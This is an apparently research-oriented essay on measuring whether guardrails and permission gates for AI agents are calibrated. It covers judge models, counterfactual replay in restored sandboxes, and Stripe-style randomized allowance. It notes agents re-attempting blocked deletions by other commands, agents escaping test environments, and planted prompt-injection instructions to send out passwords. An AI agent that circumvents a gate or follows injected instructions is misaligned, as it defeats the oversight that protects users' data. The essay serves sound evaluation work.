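A judge who reads the simulated session may not notice that the resulting data is wrong, because the tool's reply can still be correct. For example, a simulated tool might correctly report that it had deleted a branch but leave out the other records that the deletion would have altered. When a call made at least three changes and the model got the resulting data wrong, four of the seven models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases.

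Liu and colleagues gave their models the true starting data, but a simulator of a stopped command may not have it. For example, if the log doesn't show whether a branch holds unmerged work, the simulator has to fill in the answer. The simulated harm rate then depends on the model's assumptions about what was on the server.

Hand-built simulations can also hide harm. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) examines whether agents stick to their instructions. During its pilot, the sandbox answered broad queries with only the fifty most compliant records, so the study could not detect when an agent strayed into records outside its task. The researchers found the fault by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. They discarded 51 runs because of this and similar faults. A developer who tried blocked queries in that sandbox could have wrongly concluded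 that they were harmless.

Simulation can overstate or understate harm. People rejected nearly a third of the failures ToolEmu flagged, but Li and colleagues find that benchmarks with more realistic environments record more unsafe behavior than less realistic ones that test similar risks.

### What "calibrated" means in three guardrail studies

Researchers also use harm labels to build gates, often called guardrails, which they may then describe as calibrated. The meaning of "calibrated" depends on what they adjusted and where the labels came from.

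*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks each action before it runs. A small neural network keeps a running summary of the session and predicts what that summary would be after the action. It then scores whether the action is itself hazardous and whether the session is building toward a hazard. A session can do so through steps that each look routine, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. The gate blocks an action if its own hazard score is too high and holds it if the combined score is too high.

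Lin and colleagues define a hazardous step as one that would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if it ran, which is close to Y(1) = 1. They trained the gate on SafetyDrift, a collection of agent sessions already labeled step by step. For three other test sets, GPT-5.1 proposed labels and two people reviewed them. The reviewers used the consequences recorded in the sessions, so some labeled actions had presumably run in a benchmark environment. The two reviewers agreed on the exact step where the hazard began in 80% to 88% of sessions. A further trial used the gate with a working agent in 100 cases, but the tools were mock tools and the judge was a language model.

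In *DreamGuard*, "calibrated" mainly describes the thresholds. Lin and colleagues took sessions labeled safe, found the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of those sessions would raise an alarm. This limits false alarms, but it does not test whether, for example, 40% of actions scored 0.4 would cause harm.

The false alarm rate didn't carry over to other data either. It was 3.7% on SafetyDrift sessions held back for testing, but between 9.8% and 29.4% on the other three test sets.

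Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, also calibrate a threshold, but their labels come from rules they constructed. They study malicious tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out and do harm only when the final call meets a hidden condition. For example, one search tool becomes harmful when a call exports results with cross-checking switched off and meets a few other conditions. Each harmful call has a safe counterpart. Two auditors checked 1,753 such pairs and, for 94.7% of them, agreed on whether to keep the pair.

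The agent made three trial calls to each tool, and the researchers recorded the replies. The final call, which carries the label, did not have to run because the hidden rule already determined whether it was harmful. Yan and colleagues then chose the threshold that scored best on training data, penalizing accepted malicious calls more than rejected normal ones. Their best gate accepted 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of normal ones. These error rates measure how well the gate learned the constructed rules, and they would apply to real compromised tools only if those tools behaved similarly.

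Yan and colleagues also tried language models as judges without training them for the task. GPT-5.4 read the full session and rejected 77.8% of malicious calls and 80.4% of normal ones, so its verdicts were no better than chance. Another model judge accepted every call. A developer who used these judges to estimate the share of harmful calls would get about 79% from GPT-5.4 and zero from the other, whatever the true share.

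Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, come closest to calibration, where stated risk matches frequency. They used nine templates to generate 428 agent plans, each already labeled safe or unsafe, so nobody had to run a plan to label it. A logistic regression turns nine features of a plan, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible, into a raw risk score. Platt scaling then fits an S-shaped curve to convert raw scores into probabilities.

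Platt scaling reduced NEXUS's expected calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013 on 128 test plans. This error is the average gap between the stated risk and the share of plans labeled unsafe. If the result holds, about 70% of the plans that NEXUS rates at 70% risk are labeled unsafe in the benchmark.

The same rating could be far too high for a working agent, because 103 of the 128 test plans were unsafe. If only 1% of an agent's real plans were unsafe, but safe and unsafe plans otherwise looked as they do in the benchmark, a plan that NEXUS rates at 50% would have a true risk of about 0.25%. Unsafe plans outnumber safe ones by about four to one in the benchmark, so a 50% rating means that the plan's features are about four times as common in safe plans as in unsafe ones. With 99 safe plans for every unsafe one, the odds against harm become roughly 400 to one.

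The published figures also seem inconsistent. With a threshold of 0.70, the score alone caught 39 of the 103 unsafe plans (37.9%). The other 64 must have scored below 0.70, and those errors alone put the Brier score above 0.045, but Hossain and colleagues report 0.041. They may have calibrated the score against a different label from the one used to count unsafe plans. They describe results on their own templates as upper bounds and say that NEXUS still needs testing on live sessions.

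### When the judge and the gate make the same mistake

Suppose a judge and a gate each misjudge whether a stopped action is harmful 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the actions, and both are wrong on about 6% of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every action and are wrong on 20% of them. A developer who saw only the agreement rate would trust the pair with identical errors more.

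A judge and a gate are likely to share some errors. Both may be language models trained on similar text, or one may have learned from the other's labels. Li and colleagues report that model judges also favor output from their own model by 5% to 7%. Even very different models will make the same mistake if the transcript they both read omits a relevant fact.

Suppose a gate stops 100 commands that would delete databases and estimates a 90% risk of harm for each. Seventy of the commands target live systems, and 30 target disposable test systems that a script rebuilds every night. The transcript shows only the servers' names. A judge reading it overlooks the possibility that some servers are disposable and labels 90 of the deletions harmful.

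| Target of the deletion | Stopped | Gate's stated risk | Judge says harmful | Would cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | 70 | 90% | 63 | 63 |
| Disposable test system | 30 | 90% | 27 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 90% | 90 | 63 |

The gate is perfectly calibrated against the judge's labels, but the true harm rate is 63% overall and zero for deletions on the test systems. The gate's Brier score is 0.09 against the judge's labels and 0.31 against the true outcomes, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by rating every deletion at 50%.

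Labeling another thousand deletions the same way would only make the wrong answer look more precise. A second judge with the same transcript would probably agree with the first, and so might a human reviewer who didn't know the servers. Training the gate on these labels would teach it to keep blocking deletions on test systems.

Human review of a model's labels is only a partial safeguard, because the labels may influence the reviewers. Li and colleagues saw a similar risk when they asked three language models to review the 450 labels in their survey, and the models suggested no change to 99.1% of them. They warn that this figure probably overstates the labels' reliability, because the models could see the existing answers. The reviewers for *DreamGuard* may have been influenced in the same way, since GPT-5.1 had already proposed labels.

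Something similar can happen when the same people write a gate's rules and its test cases. On the plans that Hossain and colleagues generated from templates, 97 of NEXUS's 98 alarms were correct. On a separate test of 200 examples, which they built to avoid the vocabulary of the gate's rules, 83% of alarms were correct. No published study appears to have measured how often a judge and a gate make the same mistakes about stopped actions, so we don't know how large this problem is in practice.

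### The case for judges

Judges can assess actions that are too dangerous to run. Developers won't wipe a production database to check a 90% risk estimate, but a judge can assess the risk by reading the command, the backup policy and the list of services that depend on the database.

A developer can measure a judge's bias wherever real outcomes exist. Suppose a judge tested on executed deletions with known results flags 90% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. If it then flags 27 of 100 stopped deletions, about ten would have caused harm. The judge would flag nine of those ten and 18 of the other 90, which makes 27. The doubly robust estimator similarly uses observed outcomes to correct a model's predictions.

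The correction again relies on the judge being equally accurate on stopped and executed actions. In the database example, it would fail if the gate had stopped every deletion on a test system, because the judge's mistake about those systems would never appear among the executed actions.

The developer could still find the mistake without running the commands. If she picked ten of the 100 stopped deletions at random and asked the servers' owners what the databases were for, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one was on a test system. Running the commands on restored copies of the servers would provide stronger evidence, but asking the owners is easier. She could then give the judge a list of disposable servers, have it relabel all 100 deletions, and give the gate the same list.

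## Replaying stopped actions in a restored environment

A developer who can copy an agent's environment can run a stopped command in the copy and see what it does, instead of asking a judge what it would have done. This method, called counterfactual replay, can't damage anything real. It works even when the gate blocks every command of some kind, because the developer decides what runs in the copy. But the result is only reliable if the copy closely matches the real environment, and some consequences can't be reproduced in a copy.

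### The procedure

Take the agent that wants to delete several remote branches. If the gate blocks the command, the developer can replay the decision as follows:

1. Save the state just before the decision: the files, the data on the shared server, the running programs and the agent's conversation so far.
2. Restore that state in a number of separate copies that have no access to real systems.
3. In half of the copies, run the blocked command and give the agent its output.
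4. In the other half, leave the branches alone and give the agent the gate's denial.
5. Let the same agent carry on in every copy until it finishes the task or reaches a step limit.
6. Check every copy for harm and compare the two halves.

A block leaves the environment as it was, so the developer can wait until one occurs before saving anything.

Suppose she lets the command run in ten copies and returns the denial in ten others. When the command runs, a colleague loses work in nine copies, and in the tenth the agent notices the mistake and restores the branch. When the agent receives the denial, it deletes the same branch with another command in four copies. The estimates for this one action are 90% for P(Y(1) = 1) and 40% for P(Y(0) = 1), so the block lowers the chance of harm by about 50 percentage points. Both figures average over the agent's randomness, since it may act differently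 each time it starts from the same state. With only ten copies each, the estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of about 60% to 98% and 17% to 69%.

Calibration requires only the copies in which the command runs, but for many different commands. With a fixed number of replays, the developer gets a more precise group average by choosing commands at random from the group and replaying each one once.

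A refusal is harder to replay if the agent never wrote a command. The developer could choose a command herself or let another model continue from the same point, but the result would depend on which command or model she chose.

"Replay" can also mean checking an old request against a new policy without executing the action, as in *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for authorizing agents' actions. This check shows whether the new policy would allow the action, but not what the action would do.

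### Why both outcomes have to be rerun

Running the blocked command in a copy and comparing the result with the original session isn't enough to isolate the command's effect, because the agent may do better or worse on a second attempt for unrelated reasons. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem for a method that changes one step of a session and lets the agent redo everything after it. An early step that doesn't matter can appear to matter, because rerunning from that step gives the agent another chance at a later step that does.

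Shah defines five kinds of change: drawing the agent's action again, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history and switching the model. For a gate, running the blocked command counts as forcing an action, and denying it counts as replacing a tool's result. If the developer reruns both cases from the same state and lets the agent continue afresh in each, the difference between the outcomes is the effect of the block.

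*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether groups of agents stay within their authorization, estimates what would have happened after a refusal without rerunning the agents. When its gate asks for confirmation, the test software grants it and the call runs. *MasDrift* then edits the finished record, replacing the result of each such call with a block and leaving every later step unchanged, so the agent never reacts to the block. *MasDrift* treats this estimate as conservative, which is reasonable for task completion, since a real agent might find another way to finish, but not for harm, since it might also find another way to delete the branches.

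*CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes the later steps, but it counts a step as responsible for a failure if any of several proposed replacements turns the failed run into a success. This is sensible for finding a repair, but estimating risk requires the average result of one particular action.

Replaying one action at a time can also mislead when two actions cause harm only together. Suppose an agent tries to move an internal file to a shared folder and later tries to make the folder public, and the gate blocks both actions. If the developer replays either command while the other stays blocked, no harm results. If she replays either command with the other allowed, it appears to cause the whole leak, so adding the two effects counts the leak twice. Shah divides the responsibility by averaging each step's effect over the possible combinations of other steps. In an artificial example where failure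 required two bad steps, his method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91. He tested the method only on artificial models with known answers, and he excludes real tools with side effects.

### ReplayRCA

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) carried out the procedure on a larger scale, but for a different purpose, which was to test whether one model could find and correct another's mistakes. Their agents compensated customers for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock in OpsWorld, a simulation of an online retailer's back office with customers, orders, refunds, stock and internal documents. OpsWorld is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same state. Before each test, the software re-executed every recorded action up to the chosen step and checked that every tool result matched the original exactly.

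To determine whether the agent had succeeded, a program rather than a model compared the final state with the correct one, down to the cent for refunds.

At the chosen step, Canale and Soulis replaced the agent's action with another model's correction and let the agent continue five times. They also replayed the agent's original action at the same step, again with five continuations, and called this the placebo. If S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

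causal repair = (1/5) Σ Sⱼ(replacement) − (1/5) Σ Sⱼ(original action).

In one run, the agent failed because its email about a customer's compensation was missing or incomplete. Nine models proposed a new email at step 43. Seven of these emails led to success in all five continuations, and the other two in four of five. Only one of five continuations succeeded with the original email, so the seven scored +80 percentage points. Another model instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and none of the five continuations succeeded. Three of the five placebo continuations, which kept the original refund, succeeded, so the change probably made matters worse.

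The placebo also shows how much chance contributed to the recorded failures. Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step of 62 failed runs, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. A developer who assumed that every failed run was certain to fail would overstate the benefit of stopping it.

In this test, which Canale and Soulis call the autopsy, 13 models read the full record of each failed run and knew that it had failed. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but no two models differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often each chose the step that most of the others chose. GPT-6 Astra came first by that measure but eighth by causal repair, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.43. This is evidence against using agreement among judges as a substitute for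 outcomes.

### Supervisors that could stop an action

The live test in *ReplayRCA* is the part of the paper closest to a permission gate. Five supervisor models each monitored the same 87 recorded runs, of which 62 had ended in failure and 25 in success. Before every irreversible action (a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock adjustment or the declaration that the task was complete), the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action with another. It could intervene only once per run and had no information about how the run ended. The net score deducts five points for each intervention.

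| Supervisor | Intervened, failing runs | Intervened, succeeding runs | Gain on failing runs (points) | Net score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 | 18.1 |

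In ordinary use, when a supervisor replaces a refund, no one sees what the refund would have led to. The placebo shows that outcome by running the original refund and letting the agent continue. Canale and Soulis therefore know that eight of GPT-6 Luna's 70 interventions were on runs that would have succeeded without intervention.

The count depends on how many runs were going to fail, which here was 71%. If only 1% of an agent's sessions were going to fail and the supervisors' error rates stayed the same, about 3% of GPT-6 Luna's interventions and 11% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's would be in those sessions. Needless interventions did little damage in OpsWorld, because the agent usually still completed the task.

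The live test still doesn't measure the effect of blocking an action. The supervisors replaced an action with a better one, while a gate returns a denial and leaves the agent to choose its next action. A developer could add a third group of copies in which the agent receives a denial. To check calibration, she would also need to ask the supervisor for a probability.

The outcome also describes the whole run, not the action the supervisor stopped. Suppose an agent is about to issue a correct refund and will later send the wrong email. A supervisor that stops the refund gets credit for catching a failing run, although the refund was harmless. This may matter for GPT-6.1 Sol, which in 40% of the failing runs intervened before the step it had identified in the autopsy. To estimate the risk of the refund itself, the developer would have to check the amount as soon as the refund was issued, as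 well as the final state.

### Keeping only stable outcomes

Canale and Soulis began with 143 candidate runs, of which 65 were successes and 78 were failures on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. They replayed the agent's own action five times at the first irreversible step of each run. They kept a failure only if at most one of the five continuations succeeded, and a success only if at least four did. This left 62 failures and 41 successes, for a total of 103 runs.

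The filter makes corrections easier to measure, because a run that fails nearly every time has the most room for improvement. But it removes the cases with the most uncertain outcomes. A run with a true 50% chance of success would pass the filter less than one time in five. If a gate rated the actions in such runs at a 50% risk, the filter would remove most of the evidence that the gate was right. A developer who wants to check calibration should replay a random sample of stopped actions and keep those with uncertain outcomes.

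Filtering also limits which agents the results apply to. All 62 failures came from three small models, 41 of them from one model. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which made 210 attempts at 70 tasks. Only three of its failures were consistent enough to become candidates. When they replayed the agent's own actions in those three runs, it succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so the filter removed all three. If stronger agents tend to fail occasionally and by chance, a test set built this way will contain few of their mistakes.

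The study's results support replaying many actions a few times each. Using one continuation instead of five changed a model's score by only 3.2 points on average, but detecting a ten-point difference between two models would take about 84 failed runs. The study used 6,258 continuations in total, averaging about six steps each.

### Whether a copy matches the original

Unlike OpsWorld, which stores its entire world in one data structure, most environments are not easy to restore. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use replay to train coding agents. They call a sandbox "forkable at horizon h" if any fixed sequence of h actions has the same distribution of results in a restored copy as in the original. If nothing in the environment is random, the resulting states must be identical. The horizon matters because a copy may be accurate only for a while. For example,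 a saved login that expires after ten minutes might last for five more steps but not for fifty.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure this property rather than assume it. They propose a replay certificate, which reports how often a restored copy agrees with a reference run when both follow the same fixed procedure. They found no such measurement in the earlier replay methods they examined, including *Causal Agent Replay* and *CausalFlow*.

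Their own test shows how a restoration can fail unnoticed. They used AgentCE-Bench, an environment for testing agents, and made its tool calls fail at random either 5% or 20% of the time. They replaced the agent with a fixed program, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each, and confirmed that the restored data was identical to the saved data.

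| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run, after restoring the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Final grade, in any comparison | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The error came from the random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. A computer usually generates such numbers as a fixed sequence from a starting value, called a seed. Suppose the live run has used forty numbers when the developer saves the state, so its next tool call depends on the forty-first. The saved data doesn't include this position, so each copy starts again from the first number. The copies then have the same tool failures as one another, but different ones from the live run.

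Anything missing from the saved state is missing from every copy, so the copies can all be wrong in the same way. Agreement between them shows only that the restoration is repeatable. To detect such errors, the developer needs to compare the copies with an independent reference, such as the live run or a state rebuilt by re-executing every recorded command from the start. The rebuilt states matched the live run in all 24 cases.

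The program repeated a failed call until it succeeded, so the final grades never changed. A developer who compared only the grades would have concluded that the copies were perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences would change a model's behavior. The differences might matter if, for example, an agent's backup command failed in the copy and the agent went ahead with the deletion anyway.

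For calibration, tool failures in the copies must occur at the right rate, but they don't have to match the live run's exact failures. Copies that share the same random numbers all encounter the same failures, so five continuations provide five samples of the agent's choices but only one of the environment's random failures. The developer can restore the random stream's position to check the copy, then give each copy different random numbers to estimate the risk.

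When a developer replays a blocked command in a copy of the environment, she has no live run to compare the result with. She can still test the copy by leaving the command blocked, repeating the commands the agent issued after the real block, and checking that the results match. She can also replay other commands that ran and whose outcomes she knows. Neither test guarantees that the blocked command would behave in the copy as it would have in the real environment, because it may depend on something that no other command used. For example, if only the blocked command touches the production database, neither test will reveal errors in the copy of that database.

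Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found two practical problems. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, restoring the database files at first had no effect and raised no error, because the program kept using an old copy in memory. When they resent four earlier requests to a hosted language model, unchanged and with the same seed, it gave a different answer each time. A developer whose agent runs on a hosted model may therefore be unable to reproduce the agent's exact decisions and have to rely on averages over several continuations.

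Averaging over continuations reduces random variation but does not correct a faulty copy, as Li and colleagues point out for their training method. If a copy wrongly shows that a branch has been merged, none of the continuations run from it will show the lost work, however many there are.

### What checkpoints cost and omit

*RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) used 12 software tasks to study how much time a coding agent's checkpoint, or saved state, recovers after a crash. Saving a checkpoint took 4.4 seconds on average, and restoring one took 9.7 seconds. Compressed checkpoints averaged about 14 megabytes.

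Running the agent takes longer. Akewar and Ranjan's 106 recovery runs used about two minutes of agent time each. At that rate, replaying 200 stopped actions once each would take about six hours. Replaying each one five times with the action allowed and five times with it stopped would take more than sixty hours.

Their checkpoints contain the project's files and the agent's conversation. They are small partly because they leave out running programs, the state of the tools' sessions, installed packages, temporary files and the .git folder, where a project keeps its history and local branches. Those omissions may be harmless for recovering from a crash during a bug fix, but a developer could not use such a checkpoint to replay the deletion of a branch, because the restored copy would have no branches.

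Ordinary logs are also unlikely to be enough for replay. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes a tool that scores whether the recorded evidence about a decision meets six preconditions for replay, without running the replay. One precondition is that the environment and the action's side effects can be re-created. The evidence format has no dedicated field for this, and the current version of the tool does not score it.

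To prepare the environments for *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li and colleagues ran the reference solution to each task three times, with different seeds and test orders, and discarded tasks whose results varied. This removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. They kept fixed copies of the software packages that an agent might install. They also recorded web services' responses while the reference solution ran, and returned the same responses to the same requests during training.

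When the gate blocks a web request, the service never replies, so there is no recorded response to replay. The developer has to build a working substitute for the service or have a model invent the reply, with the errors that simulated tools introduce.

### Consequences outside the copy

Cutting the copy off from real systems protects them, but it also removes many of the ways an action can cause harm. The isolation may also fail, since agents broke out of several test environments in 2026. A developer who replays the commands her gate rated most dangerous should therefore leave valid passwords and access keys out of the copy.

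Other people's reactions are the hardest consequences to reproduce. If an agent emails a customer the wrong refund amount, the customer might complain, accept it or never read the message. OpsWorld can check an email's recipient and required content, but nobody receives it. An isolated copy of the environment also has no outside readers who might find a confidential report that the agent published.

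Payments raise a similar problem. A copy can record that the agent refunded €500 instead of €50, but no money moves. The developer learns that the amount was wrong, but not whether the bank would have stopped the payment or the customer would have returned the difference. She may also be unable to save the state of a third-party service, because the company that runs it controls the data and can change the software at any time.

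Some harm also occurs after the replay has ended. For example, replaying the earlier case in which Claude chose a billing role with full control of the account would probably show no damage. The developer could count the excessive access itself as harm, but that again relies on somebody's judgment of what the access might lead to.

Most of these omissions make stopped actions look safer than they are. Suppose a gate estimates a 45% risk of harm for each of 100 actions, and 45 of them would cause harm, 30 by damaging files and 15 by exposing data to outsiders. If the replay detects only the damaged files, it will show a 30% harm rate, and a well-calibrated gate will appear to overestimate risk.

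A developer can avoid this mistake by treating an action's outcome as unknown when she cannot restore the systems it affects. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the gate blocked 200 that it had rated at a 40% risk of harm. Suppose 140 of them affect only systems that she can restore faithfully, and 56 of those cause harm when she replays them. The other 60 depend on customers or outside services. If none of the 60 would cause harm, the harm rate for all 200 is 28%, and if all of them would, it is 58%. This range includes the gate's 40% but does not confirm it. But if stopping is justified whenever the true risk is above 10%, the gate was right to stop these actions as a group, since even the low end of the range exceeds that.

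## Letting a random share of stopped actions run

A restored copy cannot show how a customer, a bank or a colleague would have reacted to a stopped action. A developer can find out by letting a small, randomly chosen share of stopped actions run for real. The payments company Stripe has used this method, randomized allowance, against card fraud. When Stripe blocks a payment, no cardholder disputes it, so the company doesn't learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

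### Card fraud at Stripe

Stripe's fraud system gives each payment a risk score, and in the simplest setup it blocks every payment that scores above 50. Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes how the company trained a new model after a year of blocking, using the same features and method as before. The new model did much worse in both validation and production because the old model had blocked much of the fraud that the new one needed to learn from.

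Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments that scored above the threshold. Random selection makes these payments a fair sample of all the high-scoring ones, even in respects that nobody recorded, so it provides overlap and prevents unobserved confounding. Stripe also knows the exact execution probability because the company set it.

Each payment that Stripe lets through in this way stands for twenty, so it gets a weight of 20. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, and 5,000 of those go through. If 4,000 of the 5,000 are fraudulent, about 80,000 of the 100,000 are, so 80% of the model's blocks are correct. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through as usual, so the model catches about 80,000 frauds out of 90,000, or 89%. Stripe uses the same weights to train the next model, so that blocked fraud is not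 underrepresented in the training data.

Letting through a uniform 5% of blocked payments allows almost certain fraud at the same rate as doubtful payments. Manapat suggests budgeting for the losses, for example by allowing $10,000 of fraud a month, and spending most of the budget near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain. Stripe therefore let through a smaller share of payments as the fraud score rose. The table is adapted from his example.

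| Score | Chance of going through | What happened | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Went through, legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Went through, fraudulent | 1 |
| 55 | 30% | Blocked, outcome unknown | none |
| About 60 | 25% | Went through, legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 20% | Went through, fraudulent | 5 |

The observed payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so an estimated 56% of blocks at that threshold are correct. If Stripe raised the threshold to 62, only the fraudulent payment would remain above it, and the estimate would be 100%. Five payments are far too few to support either figure. With millions of payments, Stripe can use the same records to test any number of thresholds and new models without putting them into production.

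Letting through a smaller share of higher-scoring payments makes the accuracy estimates less stable. If only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments goes through, each one that does gets a weight of 10,000. Stripe tracked its accuracy over the previous ninety days, and the figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left that period. Calibration would suffer more, because a calibration curve needs a separate harm rate at each level of risk, and the highest level would have almost no data.

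Another Stripe speaker, Senthil Nathan, also presented this kind of evaluation as a way to measure performance and obtain training data in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*. Stripe's later account, *How we built it*, does not mention it, so the company may have changed its approach. That account reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If both figures describe the same payments, every 1,000 would include about one fraudulent payment and one wrongly blocked legitimate payment, so at most about half of all blocks are correct.

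### The same method at an agent's gate

Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of audit sample for a gate inside an AI system but did not test one, so the numbers that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose a gate stops 2,000 actions that it rates at a 40% risk of harm, and the developer gives each a 5% chance of running anyway. About 100 run, and 10 of them cause harm. All the actions that run have the same weight, so the estimated risk is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%. If the rating had been correct, about 40 would have caused harm, so the rating was clearly too high.

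A smaller deployment may provide very little information. If the gate stops only 200 such actions, about ten run. One harm among the ten again gives an estimate of 10%, but the interval is about 0.3% to 45%, so it doesn't exclude the gate's 40%.

Even the larger sample doesn't show whether the gate should have allowed the actions. If stopping is justified only when the true risk is above 10%, the interval of 5% to 18% includes values on both sides of that threshold. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two percentage points would take about 860 runs, which would require more than 17,000 stopped actions if 5% of them are allowed to run.

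Chance alone separates the 1,900 actions that stay blocked from the 100 that ran, so the blocked ones can be used to estimate how often harm follows a stop, or Y(0). Suppose the agent still causes harm in 76 of them, or 4%. Blocking then reduces the harm rate by about 6 percentage points, with an interval from roughly zero to 12. That estimate is well above the 0.6-point reduction at which blocking became worthwhile in the earlier example of a lost branch, so stopping the actions may have been right even though the gate overstated the risk fourfold.

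### How many runs it takes

The number of stopped actions a developer needs to let run depends on how common harm is. The table shows the number needed to estimate a risk to within half its value, for example 10% give or take five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

| True risk | Runs needed | Harms along the way | Stopped actions needed at a 5% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23 | 9 | 460 |
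| 10% | 138 | 14 | 2,800 |
| 1% | 1,520 | 15 | 30,400 |
| 0.1% | 15,350 | 15 | 307,000 |

As harm becomes rarer, the number of runs needed for a good estimate rises steeply, but the number of harms levels off at about 15. A developer might accept losing 15 branches to get that estimate, but would not accept losing 15 production databases, even if the losses were spread over a long time.

The goal may be only to show that a risk is very low. If none of n independent runs causes harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n (the "rule of three"), because at a true risk of 3/n, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is about 5%. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 harmless runs. If one run causes harm, the required number rises to about 4,700.

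If 5% of stopped actions are allowed to run, 3,000 runs require 60,000 stopped actions. Anthropic's March figures for auto mode imply about 40 blocks per 10,000 calls, so the agent would need to make about 15 million calls. The blocked actions would also all have to be similar enough for one risk figure to describe them.

Small groups are also hard to assess. If 1% of the 2,000 stopped actions concern disposable test servers, letting a random 5% run would include about one of them. The overall estimate could be accurate while the gate remained badly wrong about test servers.

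### Retries, attackers and late discoveries

The calculations assume that the runs are independent. Manapat points out that this assumption fails for payments, because a fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. He recommends treating the whole checkout session as one event and either allowing every attempt in it or blocking them all.

Agents retry blocked actions, so a separate random draw for each attempt would give the same action many chances to run. A developer could instead make one draw per session and apply it only to the first action the gate stops. Retries then get no extra chance to run, but this design yields no data on later stops. Letting all of a session's risky actions run would also solve the retry problem, but it would measure what happens when the gate is off, not the risk of one action while the gate keeps working.

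The risk of attacks is another reason to limit the random draw. If a web page contains planted instructions to send out passwords, letting 5% of stopped actions run means that about 5% of the stopped attempts to follow those instructions will go through. The developer can exclude actions that look like attacks, but then she learns nothing from the draw about whether the gate identifies attacks correctly.

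An unpredictable draw is safer than a fixed schedule, such as allowing every twentieth stopped action, because anyone who could count the stops would know when the next action would get through. For every action, Stripe's method records the score, the probability of allowing the action, the model's original decision and the decision that took effect. An agent's developer would need the same record.

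The developer would also have to wait before counting harms. Cardholders can take weeks or months to notice fraud, so Stripe waits about sixty days for disputes to arrive before it trains on a month's payments. Similarly, a colleague may not notice that a branch was deleted until returning to the project. If the developer checks after one day, the sampled actions will look safer than they were.

### What learning is worth

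A developer who lets a random sample of stopped actions run accepts some harm now to make better decisions later. Computer scientists have studied this tradeoff since the 1990s as "apple tasting", and *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) is the standard reference. A learner receives apples one at a time and must taste or discard each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but only tasting reveals which kind of apple it was. Letting an action run through a gate corresponds to tasting an apple.

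A later paper with the same main title, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, reports the original result for cases without noise, in which some fixed rule determines every outcome. Suppose that a learner who sees every outcome would wrongly allow at most M₊ harmful actions and wrongly stop at most M₋ harmless ones. A learner who sees only the outcomes of allowed actions can then keep the expected number of mistakes over T decisions to

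M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

With M₊ = 5, M₋ = 4 and 10,000 decisions, the limit is 405 mistakes, compared with nine under full feedback. The formula comes from a simple strategy in which, with probability p, the learner runs an action it would otherwise stop. This adds at most pT mistakes from running harmful actions. Each of the four errors about harmless actions persists until one of the wrongly stopped actions runs, which takes 1/p stops on average. At p = 2%, both totals are 200, and any other p makes their sum larger.

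The best p is √(M₋/T), so it falls as the number of decisions grows. Over a million decisions, the best p is 0.2% and the limit is 4,005 mistakes, or 0.4% of decisions instead of 4%. A widely used gate can therefore sample a much smaller share of its stopped actions than a rarely used one.

Raman and colleagues also show that the number of mistakes depends on whether the exception is a harmful command or a safe one. If exactly one kind of command is harmful, the learner can allow everything until that command causes harm, and it makes one mistake. Its mistakes grow with √T if exactly one kind out of an unlimited number is safe, because it has to keep trying commands that are nearly always harmful. A gate for dangerous actions is closer to the second case if most of what it stops is dangerous.

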